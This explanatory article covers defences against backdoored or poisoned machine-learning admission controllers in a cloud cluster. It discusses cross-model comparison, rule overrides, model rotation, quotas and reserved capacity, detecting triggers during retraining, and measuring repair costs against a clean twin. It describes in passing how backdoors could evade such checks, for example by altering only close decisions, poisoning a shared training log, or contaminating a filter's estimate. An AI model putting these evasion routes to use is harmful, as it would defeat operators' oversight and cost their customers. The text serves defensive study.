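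An operator can give each request to a second model and compare its decision with the first model's, without knowing what the trigger looks like. This works if the second model does not have the same backdoor, so its training data, code and supplier should all be different.

Even two clean models will sometimes disagree, mainly on close decisions. In the ten-slot cluster, accepting a $1 basic job loses an expected 17 cents net when seven slots are busy, but $1.87 when nine are. The operator should therefore investigate disagreements starting with those estimated to be most costly. A backdoor that changes only close decisions would be hard to find this way, but each changed decision would lose little revenue.

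The operator can check the model's decisions against a written rule, which an attacker cannot poison through training data unless the operator sets its thresholds from the same log. Following the rule everywhere would lose whatever the learned model gains, such as the 15% gain over a tuned threshold that Fox and colleagues' edge controller achieved. The operator can keep most of that gain by letting the rule override the model only when the model's decision looks very harmful.

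*Moving Target Defense based Secured Network Slicing System in the O-RAN Architecture* describes a system that picks at random from a set of trained service admission controllers with different configurations but similar performance. An attacker who has learned to mislead one controller cannot be sure of facing it next time. The paper reports that this made admission more robust to the run-time attacks mentioned earlier, which involve no hidden trigger.

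Rotating among several models can help against a backdoor only if some of them are clean. If one of five models is backdoored and each request goes to a model chosen at random, a request containing the trigger has a 20% chance of reaching the backdoored model. An attacker who sends ten such requests has an 89% chance of at least one success, and a single accepted job may hold its slot for hours.

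Rotation may give no protection if all five models learned from the same poisoned log or tampered simulator, or were trained with the same compromised library. Using different network designs does not solve this, since the poisoned traffic that Severi and colleagues tested worked on both neural networks and decision trees. An operator who already runs five models would learn more by sending every request to all of them and recording where they disagree, provided that at least one was trained on data from a separate source.

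### Limits that do not depend on the model

Quotas, reserved capacity and overall caps work without a detector, because they limit the effect of any admission decision. In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of these limits in a simulated image-recognition service. The attack sent unnecessary work to a shared server, as a backdoor would if it made the controller accept too much, but it did not involve a backdoor.

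In this service, a small model on a user's device answers when it is confident and sends other images to a larger model in the cloud. The attackers altered images slightly to make the device model uncertain, which raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. The cloud could process about 36.5 images a second, and requests began to queue.

Gu and colleagues placed several limits in front of the cloud model. Each client received a supply of tokens and spent one for every image sent there. The supply held at most five tokens and refilled at 0.69 a second. Over W seconds, a client could therefore send at most

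5 + 0.69 × W

images, or 2,489 in an hour. The system also kept 32 of the 64 places in the queue for authenticated clients and served them first. An optional cap limited all unauthenticated clients together to a burst of 20 images and then 14.95 a second.

Per-client quotas fail when an attacker can create many identities. In one test, 25 attackers used 250 identities, each sending an image to the cloud only once every ten seconds. Each identity stayed well below the quota, but together they sent 25 images a second. Reserved places and priority still protected authenticated clients. Only 0.1% of their cloud requests took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% for honest clients without authentication.

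Adding the overall cap almost eliminated these delays, partly because refused images got the device model's answer instead. The researchers estimate that this lowered accuracy for honest clients from 89.7% to 85.5%. The cap does not separate honest images from hostile ones. Honest unauthenticated clients sent about six images a second to the cloud and the attackers sent 25, and the cap admitted about 15 of these 31. If it refused both kinds at the same rate, about half of the honest images were refused.

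The simulation used processing times measured on real hardware but left out network delays. Each refusal would do more harm in an admission service, because a refused job has no weaker model to fall back on. A paying cloud customer who exploits a backdoor is authenticated, so giving authenticated clients priority would protect that customer too.

Quotas can still limit the damage from an "accept" backdoor. Suppose the ten-slot cluster allows each basic customer only one running job. An attacker who keeps one job running continuously leaves nine slots for everyone else, and the share of premium requests that find no slot rises from 4.3% to 7.5%. With five accounts, the attacker could occupy five slots, and the share would reach 36%. The operator therefore also needs a cap on the total number of running basic jobs or a check that makes new accounts hard to obtain.

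Reserved capacity protects the most valuable slots. If a fixed rule refuses every basic job once eight slots are busy, no trigger can get a basic job into the ninth or tenth slot. The largest expected loss of premium income from a wrong acceptance then falls from $2.87 to $1.17.

None of these limits stops a backdoor that makes the model refuse good customers. To prevent that, the operator needs a rule that forces acceptance, such as accepting every premium job whose fee covers its cost while at least three slots are free. In the healthy ten-slot cluster, this condition holds for 78% of premium requests. The rule would overturn wrong refusals of those requests and leave the rest to the model. The operator has to enforce all these rules outside the model, using its own count of busy slots and its own customer records.

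### Retraining without learning the attack

Demand changes over time, a process called drift, and operators retrain their models to keep up. An unfamiliar request may reflect drift that the model should learn from, or it may be a poisoned example that operators should exclude. Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) note in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* that methods that look only for drift can let poisoned examples into the new training data.

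Yudin and colleagues add random noise of increasing size to an input and measure how much the model's score changes. If the model already has a backdoor, the noise can break the trigger and reverse the decision, so scores should change most for triggered inputs, less for drifting inputs, and least for familiar ones. They tested the method on a network intrusion detector and an Android malware detector. They call the results preliminary but report strong signals for separating triggered inputs from drifting ones.

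The method works only after the model has learned the backdoor. When the first poisoned requests arrive, a clean model does not yet react to the trigger, so there is no reaction for noise to disrupt, and the requests may look like ordinary drift. For an admission model, the operator would also have to keep the load fixed and alter only the request, because near capacity a small change in occupancy can legitimately reverse a decision.

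Drift also affects the subspace filter. New kinds of demand increase the residual and cause false alarms, so the operator must periodically re-estimate the safe subspace. Using live data for this is risky because it may contain the trigger. When 10% of the inputs used for the estimate were contaminated, the filter's recovery against the unconfined BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero because it then treated the trigger as normal. Fresh runs in a closed test environment avoid contamination, but they help only if they include the new demand.

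### What a repair really costs

An operator who finds a backdoor may try to repair the model instead of replacing it, for example by training it further on clean data or removing suspicious neurons. Researchers usually report the cost of a repair as the drop in the poisoned model's accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, argue that this mixes the effect of removing the backdoor with what the repair would do to any model. They apply the same repair to a twin trained in the same way but without the poison, and measure what the twin loses. (The twins in their main tests had at most ten poisoned images, too few to plant a working backdoor.)

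The clean twin matters because a backdoored model may earn unusually little before the repair. Suppose a backdoored model for the two-slot cluster earns $80 an hour before the repair and $82 after it, so the repair appears to raise revenue by $2 an hour. If the same repair lowers the clean twin's revenue by $2 an hour, from $84 to $82, the apparent gain came from the backdoored model's low starting revenue.

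Xu and colleagues found this effect in BackdoorBench, a widely used collection of tests for image classifiers. The training settings for three of its 16 attacks never lowered the learning rate, which left the poisoned models with low accuracy. In their main test of one such attack, three repairs based on further training raised a clean twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. After the researchers corrected the setting, the same repairs lowered it by an average of 0.78 points.

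On a standard attack from the same collection, seven of eight repairs reduced the clean twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined it. The loss also depends on how much clean data the repair has. With one repair, which removes neurons and then retrains the model, a clean model lost 3.79 points when the repair used 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when it used all of it. These figures are for image classifiers, but an admission operator could make the same comparison in revenue by repairing a clean reference model alongside the suspect one. The operator would need a trusted log or simulator for both the repair and the reference.
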